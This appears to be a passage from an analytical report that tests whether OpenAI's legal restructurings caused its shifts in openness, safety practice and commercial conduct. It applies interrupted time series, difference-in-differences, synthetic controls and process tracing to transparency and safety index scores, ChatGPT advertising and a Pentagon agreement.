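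The method needs many measurements, a stable earlier trend and no other shock at the same date. In *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (2015), Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues warn against using it when the trend is not a straight line and cannot be transformed into one, when the change comes in stages, or when the population changes during the study period. Researchers can sometimes correct for these problems with good data. All three apply to OpenAI: its revenue has grown along a steep curve, its legal form changed in stages and its staff tripled in a year.

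Whether OpenAI's revenue growth sped up or slowed after the recapitalisation depends on whether it is measured in dollars or percentages. Annualised revenue rose by about $14 billion in the year before the recapitalisation and by about $30 billion in the year after, to $50 billion, so growth in dollars more than doubled. But revenue had been at least tripling every year, and another tripling would have taken it to $60 billion, so percentage growth slowed. Percentages are the better measure for a company growing this fast. The slowdown doesn't show that the new form hurt the business, though, because growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger.

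Revenue growth is also the easiest of OpenAI's changes to measure. Outsiders know roughly how long safety testing took for only a handful of models, and their best figure for the safety team's share of computing power comes from one set of interviews. That is too little data for any statistical method to find a trend.

OpenAI's tax filings provide a yearly record of its mission, which it had to state in them as a charity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. She quotes six versions, which makes five changes, not the six in the title. OpenAI dropped a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" in the filing for 2018 and added the word "safely" in the one for 2022. In the one for 2024, it cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. Alnoor Ebrahim,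 a Tufts University professor who noticed this last change, thought it signalled that OpenAI now put profits ahead of safety.

The new mission sentence in OpenAI's filing for 2024 is almost identical to the mission in its 2018 Charter, which predates the capped-profit company, although the Charter went on to promise "safe and beneficial AGI". The filing's release in November 2025, just after the recapitalisation, therefore supports Ebrahim less than it seems to. Older filings also described a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" until 2023, four years after OpenAI let in investors who wanted a return. The wording has therefore been a poor guide to what OpenAI was doing in any particular year. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that it will be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

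### Changes that came before the new form

Before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, its leaders already planned to publish less. On 2 January 2016, less than four weeks after OpenAI became a nonprofit corporation, Sutskever emailed Musk about becoming less open. But he also wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", because it helped with recruitment. UPI (2024) quotes this part of the email, which OpenAI replaced with an ellipsis in the body of its own post.

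This is good evidence that secrecy did not begin with investors. It also suggests one way corporate form could have mattered later. If OpenAI published partly to attract researchers, it had less need to publish once it could offer them shares.

The 2018 Charter made the plan public. It said that OpenAI published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, releasing only a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter's sentence, gave concern about misuse as the reason, and called the decision an experiment that might be wrong.

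OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, 25 days after it announced GPT-2, so going by the public dates, the new form cannot have caused the secrecy about GPT-2. But a court filing by OpenAI (2025) states that OpenAI LP came into existence on 19 September 2018, almost five months before the GPT-2 announcement. The board had spent that year considering how to reorganise. Whether the secrecy came before or after the new form depends on which date one uses.

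OpenAI's next steps fit the commercial explanation badly. It released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and The Verge (2019) reported in November that it had released the full model after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". Comparing February with November would suggest that the capped-profit company made OpenAI more open, but by November other researchers had reproduced the work, so keeping the model private would have achieved little. A single model is also a very small sample, and OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through paid access.

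In the March 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote, "Our day-to-day work is not changing." That was probably true at the time. OpenAI had nothing to sell until fifteen months later. But four months after the announcement, Fortune (2019) reported a large investment by Microsoft, so there was more than one shock in 2019.

### Changes far from any legal date

Many of the changes people complain about happened years before or after OpenAI changed its legal structure. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk objected to OpenAI's secrecy about the internal design of ChatGPT's latest version, according to Michigan Public (2024). That model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, four years after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company and two and a half years before the recapitalisation.

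A new legal form could still take four years to have its full effect, because investors have to arrive, expect a return and gain influence, and managers have to start anticipating what investors want. But an interrupted time series is poor at detecting effects with long and uncertain delays. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore studied the smoking ban's effect on heart problems rather than lung cancer. For slow diseases, they suggest measuring an earlier step, such as how many people smoke. At OpenAI, an equivalent might be how often managers mention revenue when deciding what to publish, but outsiders have no record of this.

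Researchers should also decide in advance what effect they expect and how soon. Otherwise they can try different delays until one fits. OpenAI's court filing contains plenty of dates to try. The company set up another entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, on 28 December 2022, four weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and converted OpenAI LP into a limited liability company on 23 January 2023. Few people count these as transitions, but someone who wanted a legal explanation for ChatGPT subscriptions could find a legal change within weeks of their introduction.

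### The autumn of 2025

The recapitalisation has the opposite problem, because too much else happened around the same time. The first entry in the table below is from Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025). Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more*, Goldman's *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal* (2025), and Bass and Ghaffary's *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (2025) cover the chip deals. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) cover the video apps, and S&P Global (2025) covers the apps inside ChatGPT. Fortune's October newsletter and November report (both 2025) cover the PayPal and Amazon agreements. PPC Land and Morris, in *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' as Rivals Surge Ahead in the AI Race*, cover the rivals' models.

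| Date in 2025 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | OpenAI says the nonprofit's stake will exceed $100 billion | Legal form |
| Late September | Nvidia plans to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installs its chips | Compute |
| Late September | Meta announces Vibes, an app for AI videos | Rival |
| 30 September | OpenAI launches Sora 2 and its own video app | Product |
| 6 October | Chip deal with AMD | Compute |
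| October | Other companies' apps start to run inside ChatGPT | Product |
| 13 October | Chip deal with Broadcom | Compute |
| Mid-October | Altman says ChatGPT's restrictions will loosen | Product |
| October | "Code orange" | Alert |
| 28 October | Recapitalisation closes | Legal form |
| Late October | PayPal agrees to handle purchases in ChatGPT from 2026 | Product |
| 3 November | $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon | Compute |
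| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 | Rival |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beats OpenAI's model on public tests | Rival |
| 1 December | "Code red" | Alert |

Most of OpenAI's big commitments came before the recapitalisation closed. By 13 October, according to Bass and Ghaffary, its deals for data centres and chips already easily exceeded $1 trillion. The Amazon contract is more likely to be an effect of the recapitalisation, because it came six days after the close and, as Fortune reported, the agreement that completed the restructuring also ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. But Microsoft could have given up those contractual rights without any change in OpenAI's legal form. The rights were also not fully exclusive, since OpenAI had already begun using Google's cloud that summer, according to Quartz.

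The recapitalisation removed the caps, altered directors' duties, lifted restrictions on raising capital and rewrote the terms with Microsoft, all at once. Even perfect monthly measurements would show only the combined effect of these changes.

Simply counting OpenAI's consumer apps before and after the recapitalisation could mislead. OpenAI launched the Sora video app a month before the recapitalisation and withdrew it by 26 April 2026, so the app would be counted just before the change in corporate form but not six months after it. The more likely reasons for the launch and withdrawal are unrelated to corporate form. Meta had announced a rival video app the week before the launch, and OpenAI was cutting expensive side projects by the following spring.

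Researchers can separate the effects of two shocks when they are far enough apart. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* examined monthly chickenpox cases in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, which introduced a second vaccine dose in July 2014 and wider public health measures in January 2020. The vaccine change coincided with an immediate fall of about 0.75 monthly cases per 100,000 people. The researchers had five and a half years of data between the two changes, whereas at OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 the next shock usually came within two weeks.

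### Acting on a change before it happens

Changes in OpenAI's conduct that came before a change in its corporate form don't rule out an effect of form, because people act on changes they expect. For example, a couple may move to a bigger home because they are expecting a baby.

Researchers take into account preparations made before a change takes effect. In 2004 Britain began paying family doctors for meeting targets, and doctors knew about the proposed targets the year before. Kontopantelis and colleagues treated that year as preparatory and compared the scheme's third year with the year before the preparations.

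OpenAI's preparations lasted longer. According to OpenAI, Brockman told Musk in July 2017 that it should be a research nonprofit until the end of that year and a for-profit from 2018. OpenAI announced its capped-profit structure almost 20 months after that conversation. Excluding those months would leave only OpenAI's first year and a half as the "before". For the recapitalisation, the preparatory period should cover at least Delaware's review, which lasted a year or more, and investors had already made their funding conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2024.

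Anticipation explains some early changes better than others. It can't easily explain the email of January 2016, because the founders had chosen a nonprofit alone and did not plan to change that until 2017, although Musk had suggested before the founding that an ordinary corporation beside a nonprofit might work better. Anticipation could explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 while it was looking for investors, but then it would be odd that OpenAI gave the model away nine months later. The safety framework of April 2025, with its clause about rivals, came six months before the recapitalisation but well after people had begun to expect one.

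Expectations about the nonprofit's control also changed during 2025, which allows a sharper test. The plan of December 2024 would have ended that control, but on 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep it, as Not For Private Gain (2025) noted in a follow-up letter. If the expected loss of control had made OpenAI less careful, it should have been least careful in those four months and somewhat more careful afterwards. OpenAI adopted the revised safety framework and released the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, then released the less flattering GPT-5 in August, which fits that pattern.

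Other events don't fit. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version a week before it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October Altman announced that OpenAI would "safely relax" restrictions on ChatGPT (Lima-Strong, 2025, *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI’s Restructuring*), although by then everyone expected the nonprofit to stay in charge. With so few events, a partial match could easily be chance, and users' complaints and competition explain most of the events more directly.

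Expectations could also have made OpenAI more careful. While it needed the approval of two attorneys general, it had good reason to avoid a scandal. If it was unusually careful in those months, comparing them with the months afterwards would exaggerate the effect of the new form.

If someone explains every early change as anticipation of the new corporate form and every late change as its slow effect, no date could count against corporate form as the cause. Anyone who argues from anticipation needs evidence of what people were thinking at the time, such as a 2018 memo proposing to keep a model private because investors were on their way.

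### When one cause works through another

Better dates would still leave a deeper problem. The cost of compute may have caused both the new form and some of the new conduct. In words, the causes would run like this:

- rising cost → more commercial conduct
- rising cost → new legal form → more commercial conduct

Imagine a laboratory with a "commercialisation score" of 20 (all the numbers here are invented). Rising costs add 6 points directly, because the laboratory needs money and starts selling things. They also lead the laboratory to adopt a new legal form, which adds another 4 points because the new investors want growth. The score ends at 30. The table gives the score for every combination of costs and legal form, including the two in which only one of them changes.

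| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost stays low** | 20 | 24 |
| **Cost rises** | 26 | 30 |

The laboratory's score rose from 20 to 30 after its legal change. Under the old form, the same rise in cost would have brought the score to 26, so the new form added only 4 points. Someone who compares only before and after would credit the new form with all 10.

Yet the rise in cost is responsible for all 10 points, because if cost had stayed low, the laboratory would have kept its old form and its score of 20. Form accounts for 4 points and cost for 10. These add up to 14, more than the 10-point rise, because 4 of the points needed both the rise in cost and the new form, so they count towards both causes.

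The cost of compute could therefore have started the whole process even if keeping the old corporate form would have prevented part of the result.

Monthly measurements could give the right answer for the invented laboratory. If cost rose first and the legal form changed later, the score would be 26 just before the form changed and 30 just after, a jump of 4. But the measurements could still understate the effect if managers had already begun to act as their future investors would want. The score might then be 29 when the form changed, and the jump would be only 1.

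### Why there is no percentage due to form

A simple before-and-after comparison measures how much conduct changed between two dates, whatever the reason. An interrupted time series tests whether conduct departed from its earlier trend when the corporate form changed, but it shows the effect of the new form only if nothing else that affected conduct happened at the same time. A comparison with similar companies can help show how conduct would have changed anyway. To learn why people made a particular decision, researchers need the record of how they made it.

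None of this shows what percentage of OpenAI's change is due to its corporate form. In the first invented laboratory, 40 percent looks reasonable because the direct effect of cost and the effect of form add up to 10. In a second invented laboratory, legal form matters only when the laboratory needs a lot of money. Its scores might look like this.

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost stays low** | 20 | 20 |
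| **Cost rises** | 22 | 30 |

If the form changes first, it adds nothing, and the rise in cost then adds 10. If cost rises first, it adds 2, and the new form then adds 8. The share due to form is therefore 0 percent or 80 percent, depending on which cause one counts first.

One solution is to average the two orders, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. In the second laboratory, this gives the form 4 points and cost 6, so the form's share is 40 percent, as in the first. But that share wouldn't help someone decide whether to block the new form after cost had risen, because blocking it would have lowered the score by 4 in the first laboratory and by 8 in the second.

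OpenAI probably resembles the second laboratory more than the first. Being able to sell ordinary shares matters much more to a company that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computers than to one that doesn't need investors.

Narrower questions do have answers, even if they are hard to find. In 2025 the attorneys general needed to know how OpenAI would behave with and without the nonprofit's control, given the costs, rivals and users it already had. In the tables, this is the difference between the two scores in the bottom row. The attorneys general could refuse to let the nonprofit give up control, but they could not lower the price of chips, so they did not need to know how much of OpenAI's past the cost of compute explained.

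## Whether other AI companies changed in the same way

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is another way to separate causes that overlap in its own history. Google, Anthropic and Meta also faced rising compute costs, sudden public demand for chatbots and strong competition, but none of them went through OpenAI's legal transitions. If they changed as much as OpenAI did, these shared pressures explain more of its conduct. Any greater change at OpenAI would point to a cause particular to it, which could be its corporate form but also its leaders or the size of its consumer audience.

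### Subtracting the rivals' change

Difference-in-differences, the method researchers applied to hospitals that became for-profit, turns this idea into a subtraction:

effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (rivals after − rivals before)

The second bracket estimates how much OpenAI would have changed anyway. The method assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have changed by the same amount as its rivals, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. The companies don't have to start at the same level.

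The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies' conduct that covers several years. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, such as training data, hardware and the results of risk tests. The 2023 scores below for OpenAI, Google and Meta are from Silicon Republic's *Leading AI models are lacking in transparency, report claims*. The other scores come from the scores and yearly changes in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

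| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average of the three rivals | 43.3 | 52.7 | 39.3 | −4 |

OpenAI lost 13 points for transparency, while its rivals lost 4 on average. On the face of it, something particular to OpenAI explains the 9-point difference.

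The result depends heavily on the starting year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI lost 14 points and its rivals lost 13.3. Nearly all of the nine-point gap opened between October 2023 and May 2024, when the rivals gained 9.3 points on average and OpenAI gained 1.

The board dismissed Altman during those months, but there is a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored Anthropic and Google on new models but OpenAI on GPT-4 for a second time. It also scored Meta on the same model twice, though, and Meta still gained six points. In 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves, but for the 2024 edition they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. OpenAI could therefore probably have disclosed more if it had wanted to.

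The result depends even more on which rivals OpenAI is compared with than on which year is chosen. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI did 23 points worse than Anthropic but 10 points better than Meta. Meta, an ordinary listed corporation, lost more points than OpenAI without changing its legal form.

A common check is to treat each rival as the special case and compare it with the other three companies. This gives +9.7 for Google, +21.7 for Anthropic and −22.3 for Meta, so OpenAI's −9 is the least unusual of the four. Even if OpenAI's had been the most unusual, there would be a one in four chance of that happening by luck. Researchers usually want a chance of one in twenty or less, which would take at least twenty companies.

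The scoring rules also changed. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new questions and left only nine unchanged. Subtraction removes the effect of a harder test if the test lowers every company's score by the same amount, but the new questions may have suited some companies better than others.

Wan and colleagues also had to prepare Anthropic's 2025 report themselves. Of the 13 companies in that edition, those that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could add unpublished information. Anthropic still scored highest of these four, so the scores may understate its lead.

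Some of OpenAI's losses reflected a real drop in what it disclosed, regardless of the rules. In 2024 it named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and explained how it enforced its usage policies, but in 2025 it named no provider and gave much less detail about enforcement.

None of this tests the recapitalisation, because companies wrote their 2025 reports in May and June and responded to their scores by September, before the deal closed in October. OpenAI was a capped-profit company in all three editions, so the scores could at most reflect an effect of its new directors or of the restructuring it expected.

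### A measure from both sides of the recapitalisation

The AI Safety Index has editions from before and after OpenAI's recapitalisation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on each company and asks outside experts to grade the company from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The table compares the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published three months before the recapitalisation, with the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

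| | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gained 0.18 on average, the same as OpenAI to two decimal places. If xAI is included, OpenAI gained 0.19 more than its rivals' average. Either way, there is no sign that OpenAI's safety practices got worse compared with theirs in the seven months after the recapitalisation.

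A real effect might still not show up in these scores. The experts rely mostly on what companies publish, and the institute cannot verify most of it. Each expert decides how much weight to give each question, and the panel gained a new member in 2026. Seven months is also a short time for new shareholders and duties to affect a company's habits.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ overall. By July its grade had fallen to a C, though its score had only slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just across a grade boundary. Its grade for governance and accountability also fell from C+ to C, while Anthropic's rose from B− to B. The governance grade partly measures corporate form itself, because one of the questions in that category is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The two companies' diverging grades therefore can't simply be read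 as an effect of corporate form on conduct.

The ranking is a problem for the view that a stronger legal form produces better conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with its own people charged with guarding the mission, but Fried and Reiter point out that a large enough majority of its stockholders can dismiss them. OpenAI's investors cannot dismiss the Foundation's board. If legal protection of the mission were decisive, OpenAI should score higher than Anthropic, yet it has scored lower on the transparency index since 2024 and in all three of these safety indexes.

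The evidence better supports a milder version of the view, since both companies with guardians score above Google DeepMind and Meta on safety. But people who set up a company with guardians probably cared more about safety to begin with, and that alone could explain the higher scores.

### Why the rivals make poor controls

When a hospital becomes for-profit, a matched hospital in another state hardly reacts, but OpenAI's rivals watch the company closely and respond to what it does. If a new legal form led OpenAI to disclose ten points less, and its rivals then felt free to disclose six points less, subtracting their change from OpenAI's would give an effect of four points. The true effect on OpenAI would be ten points, and the effect on the industry would be larger still.

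The comparison can also overstate the effect of having guardians. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush to take any profitable opportunity that a company with guardians gives up. If OpenAI turned down a contract for the sake of its mission and Google took it, the comparison would count that contract twice, once as OpenAI's restraint and once as Google's lack of restraint.

Anthropic has another problem as a control, because former OpenAI employees founded it. Each cautious researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic made OpenAI a little less cautious and Anthropic a little more so. These moves could widen the gap between the companies even if nobody's views changed and the industry as a whole stayed as cautious as before.

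Their shared origin might also have left OpenAI and Anthropic with similar habits. On the 2025 transparency index, they got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. OpenAI scored on only two that Anthropic missed, one about rewards for reporting flaws and one about deleting users' data. But Amazon and Google, which have no common history, got the same result on 82 questions, so the similarity is weak evidence of inherited habits.

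None of these companies is an ideal control, because none kept the same legal form, market and leaders throughout. Google and Meta kept their legal form and chief executives, but both reorganised their AI work and entered a market for chatbots that barely existed before ChatGPT. Anthropic kept its legal form and leaders but grew from a laboratory with no public chatbot into a company with more revenue than OpenAI.

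xAI is the least suitable. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status by May 2024 and later combined with the social network X. When Altman cited it in May 2025 as an example of a rival with that form, it no longer had it. Its safety score then fell by almost half in a year, which makes it a tempting example of what happens when a company drops a legal commitment to the public. But the fall came long after the legal change, and xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time in 2026. Meta never had a duty of public benefit, and its score rose.

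### Blending the rivals into a substitute

If no single company resembles OpenAI, a mixture of several might. A synthetic control is a weighted average of other companies, with the weights chosen to match the company of interest as closely as possible before an event. Researchers then compare the two after it. For the transparency scores, the formula is

blend = w₁ × Google + w₂ × Anthropic + w₃ × Meta

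where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone wants to know whether OpenAI became more secretive as it prepared to restructure, from late 2024 onwards. The scores for 2023 and 2024 are then the "before". The best match, meaning the one with the smallest squared gaps in those two years, is 62 percent Google, 38 percent Meta and no Anthropic.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
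| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Blend | 45.3 | 51.9 | 37.2 |
| Gap | +2.7 | −2.9 | −2.2 |

OpenAI scored 2.2 points below the blend in 2025. The blend differed from OpenAI's score by more than that in both earlier years, so the 2025 gap is no larger than the method's error.

Three companies are too few to combine into a good comparison for OpenAI. All three gained at least six points between 2023 and 2024, so any average of their scores would also gain at least six, while OpenAI gained only one. A longer record would help show whether a match was more than luck, but the index has only two editions before the 2025 one.

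Adding companies doesn't solve this. Only six, including OpenAI, have scores for all three years, which leaves at most five rivals to combine for comparison, and xAI is not among them. Some companies that joined later also differ greatly from OpenAI. IBM and Writer sell AI mainly to other businesses, which often want to know how a model was built before they rely on it. Their scores rose by 31 and 16 points in 2025, while most other companies' scores fell.

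### What the rivals did on each measure of conduct

The scores cover only part of OpenAI's conduct, and the comparison is more useful for some of the five measures than for others.

Companies with different legal forms have recently become less open. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some research and delaying papers it considered strategically important by up to six months. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, although anyone could still download it, and has since moved away from releasing its best models openly. The French company Mistral switched from an open main model to a closed one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

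Shared pressures therefore explain OpenAI's latest retreat from openness better than its corporate form does. They do much less to explain why OpenAI began withholding its best models in 2019, when Google and Meta faced no comparable race to sell chatbots and Anthropic did not exist.

The clearest parallel on testing and release is in what companies promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI used similar reasoning in April 2025 for the clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival does.

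The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this suggests that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative. Four companies with different legal forms moved in the same direction, and some cited rivals as the reason, which is good evidence that competition matters.

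A company that weakens a promise can still act cautiously, though. Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model on 30 November 2026, long after it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally.

The comparison is weak evidence of how long companies actually test their models, because there are no matching figures for the rivals. Release dates have also become harder to interpret, because government intervention has caused delays that show little about a company's own caution. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the government's request.

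There is almost no data for comparing what AI companies spend on safety. The transparency index covers how each company divides its compute among its teams, which would help show whether OpenAI's safety researchers got an unusually small share. But OpenAI and Anthropic scored no points for anything to do with compute in 2025, so OpenAI's failure to keep its 20 percent promise might be typical of the industry or exceptional.

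There is much more evidence about what companies sell and to whom. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. OpenAI's legal form can't explain a change that listed corporations also made. The companies did set different limits. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models.

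Anthropic's revenue also shows that a company can build an enormous AI business without OpenAI's history of legal changes. But every rival compared here had investors from the start or belonged to a company that did. Because no leading laboratory stayed a pure nonprofit, the comparison cannot show whether OpenAI would have become so commercial without creating the capped-profit company in 2019, which is probably the most important legal change to test.

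The companies' positions on regulation don't closely follow their corporate forms either. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that rivals, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

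The Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It did not criticize Anthropic for this. The three companies it criticized had different corporate forms. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, Google DeepMind was a division of a listed corporation, and xAI had given up its public benefit status.

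## Three decisions taken under the new structure

People who agree on when OpenAI changed and how its rivals behaved at the time can still disagree about why it made a particular decision. Process tracing is a method for settling such disagreements. A researcher takes one decision, works out what evidence to expect in emails, minutes, testimony and dates under each explanation, and then looks for it.

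Some evidence works as a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain under consideration. For example, if OpenAI's safety committee ordered a pause in training, its members must have heard about the danger before the pause began. Showing that they had heard proves little, since a committee can know about a danger and do nothing, but evidence that they first heard a week after the pause began would almost rule out the explanation.

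Other evidence, such as a dated order from the committee's chair, works as a smoking-gun test because it would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. Failing to find such an order means little, because people often settle things by phone and companies keep their minutes private.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on the difference. Let p be the probability that an explanation is right before anyone looks, a the chance of finding the evidence if it is right, and b the chance of finding it if it is wrong. Finding the evidence then changes the probability to

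pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table starts from a probability of 30 percent and uses invented values for a and b.

| | Probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop test (a = 95%, b = 60%) | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking-gun test (a = 20%, b = 2%) | 81% | 26% |

Since October 2025, OpenAI has put advertising in ChatGPT, signed an agreement with the Pentagon and twice paused training. The predictions below deserve some suspicion because it is easy to "predict" a known outcome. Most of the public record also comes from OpenAI.

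### Advertising in ChatGPT

If corporate form drove the decision to sell advertising, OpenAI should have made it after October 2025, when investors' returns were no longer capped. If the cost of compute drove it, OpenAI should have turned to advertising whenever subscriptions didn't cover its bills. If ChatGPT's success drove it, the adverts should go to the huge number of people who use ChatGPT without paying.

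Competition could push OpenAI toward adverts or away from them. Google can pay for a free chatbot out of its search business, which presses OpenAI to find similar income, but users who dislike adverts can leave. Employees who own shares should welcome the money, though researchers might object. Altman had said publicly that he disliked the idea, so based on his preferences one would expect a long delay.

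At Harvard in May 2024, Altman called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort". That December Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was considering adverts, then clarified that it had no active plans for them. By April 2025, according to The Information, OpenAI was forecasting $1 billion in revenue from non-paying users in 2026 and about $25 billion in 2029. In May it announced that Fidji Simo, who had worked on advertising at Facebook, would run its products.

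All of this happened before the recapitalisation, so the simplest version of the argument from corporate form, that the new form caused these changes, fails a hoop test. Managers could still have been preparing for the ordinary shares that OpenAI was already planning, but showing this would require evidence such as a memo linking adverts to the new shareholders' expectations.

The "code red" of December 2025 delayed the adverts by only weeks. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced a test in the United States, which began on 9 February with adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI promised to label the adverts, keep them from influencing answers, keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health or politics, and not sell conversations to advertisers. Altman said the reason was that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it.

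The choice of which users see adverts fits the explanation that combines the cost of compute with ChatGPT's success. But companies with ordinary shareholders also show adverts mainly to people who pay little, so the choice doesn't favour one explanation over another.

Early revenue from the advertising test was small. By late March it was running at more than $100 million a year, about half a percent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. A full year at that rate would cover less than a day of OpenAI's forecast computing costs for 2026. If OpenAI introduced advertising because of its costs, it must have been counting on advertising revenue to grow enormously, as its 2025 forecasts suggest.

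Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began. In a New York Times essay two days later, she wrote that she did not consider advertising immoral, since AI is expensive to run. She worried because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs without expecting anyone to use this information to sell them things. She thought the first adverts would probably follow OpenAI's rules but that later ones might not, because the income would give the company a strong reason to loosen them. She argued that Facebook had broken its early promises to users in the same way.

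Her essay is good evidence that an insider saw advertising income as a threat to OpenAI's promises. It is weaker evidence about corporate form, since California's nonprofit hospitals pursued a new source of income as eagerly as for-profit ones did. One of her proposed remedies was independent oversight with binding power over how the company uses people's data, so she evidently did not think the Foundation's existing powers were enough.

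The Foundation is not known to have acted on advertising. Its safety committee would have had a clear reason to act only if someone had presented adverts as a safety risk. The papers that managers gave the company's directors between October 2025 and January 2026 would show what reasons the managers offered, and the Foundation's minutes would show whether its board discussed advertising separately.

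### The agreement with the Pentagon

Corporate form predicts that investors with uncapped shares would want military business, but also that a Foundation with effective safety powers would insist on examining the contract first. Cost predicts an agreement only if it brings in a lot of money. ChatGPT's success predicts that OpenAI would be nervous about losing users, because consumers can delete an app in seconds. Competition predicts that OpenAI would step in when a rival lost a customer. Staff pressure predicts limits on how the military could use the models, and protests if those limits looked weak. Altman's critics would expect him to decide quickly and consult few people.

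On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That night Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI's terms resembled those Anthropic had fought for. According to Axios' *Pentagon approves OpenAI safety red lines after dumping Anthropic*, OpenAI opposed the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would run its models only in the cloud, where it could keep improving its safeguards, and researchers with security clearance would track the government's use of the models. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and relied heavily on existing law. Critics pointed out that the law lets the government buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial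 brokers.

Dozens of OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and the day before the agreement Altman had told staff that OpenAI shared those limits. After protests from staff and users, he announced amendments on Monday 2 March. The new wording barred deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further change to the contract. Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned that week, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

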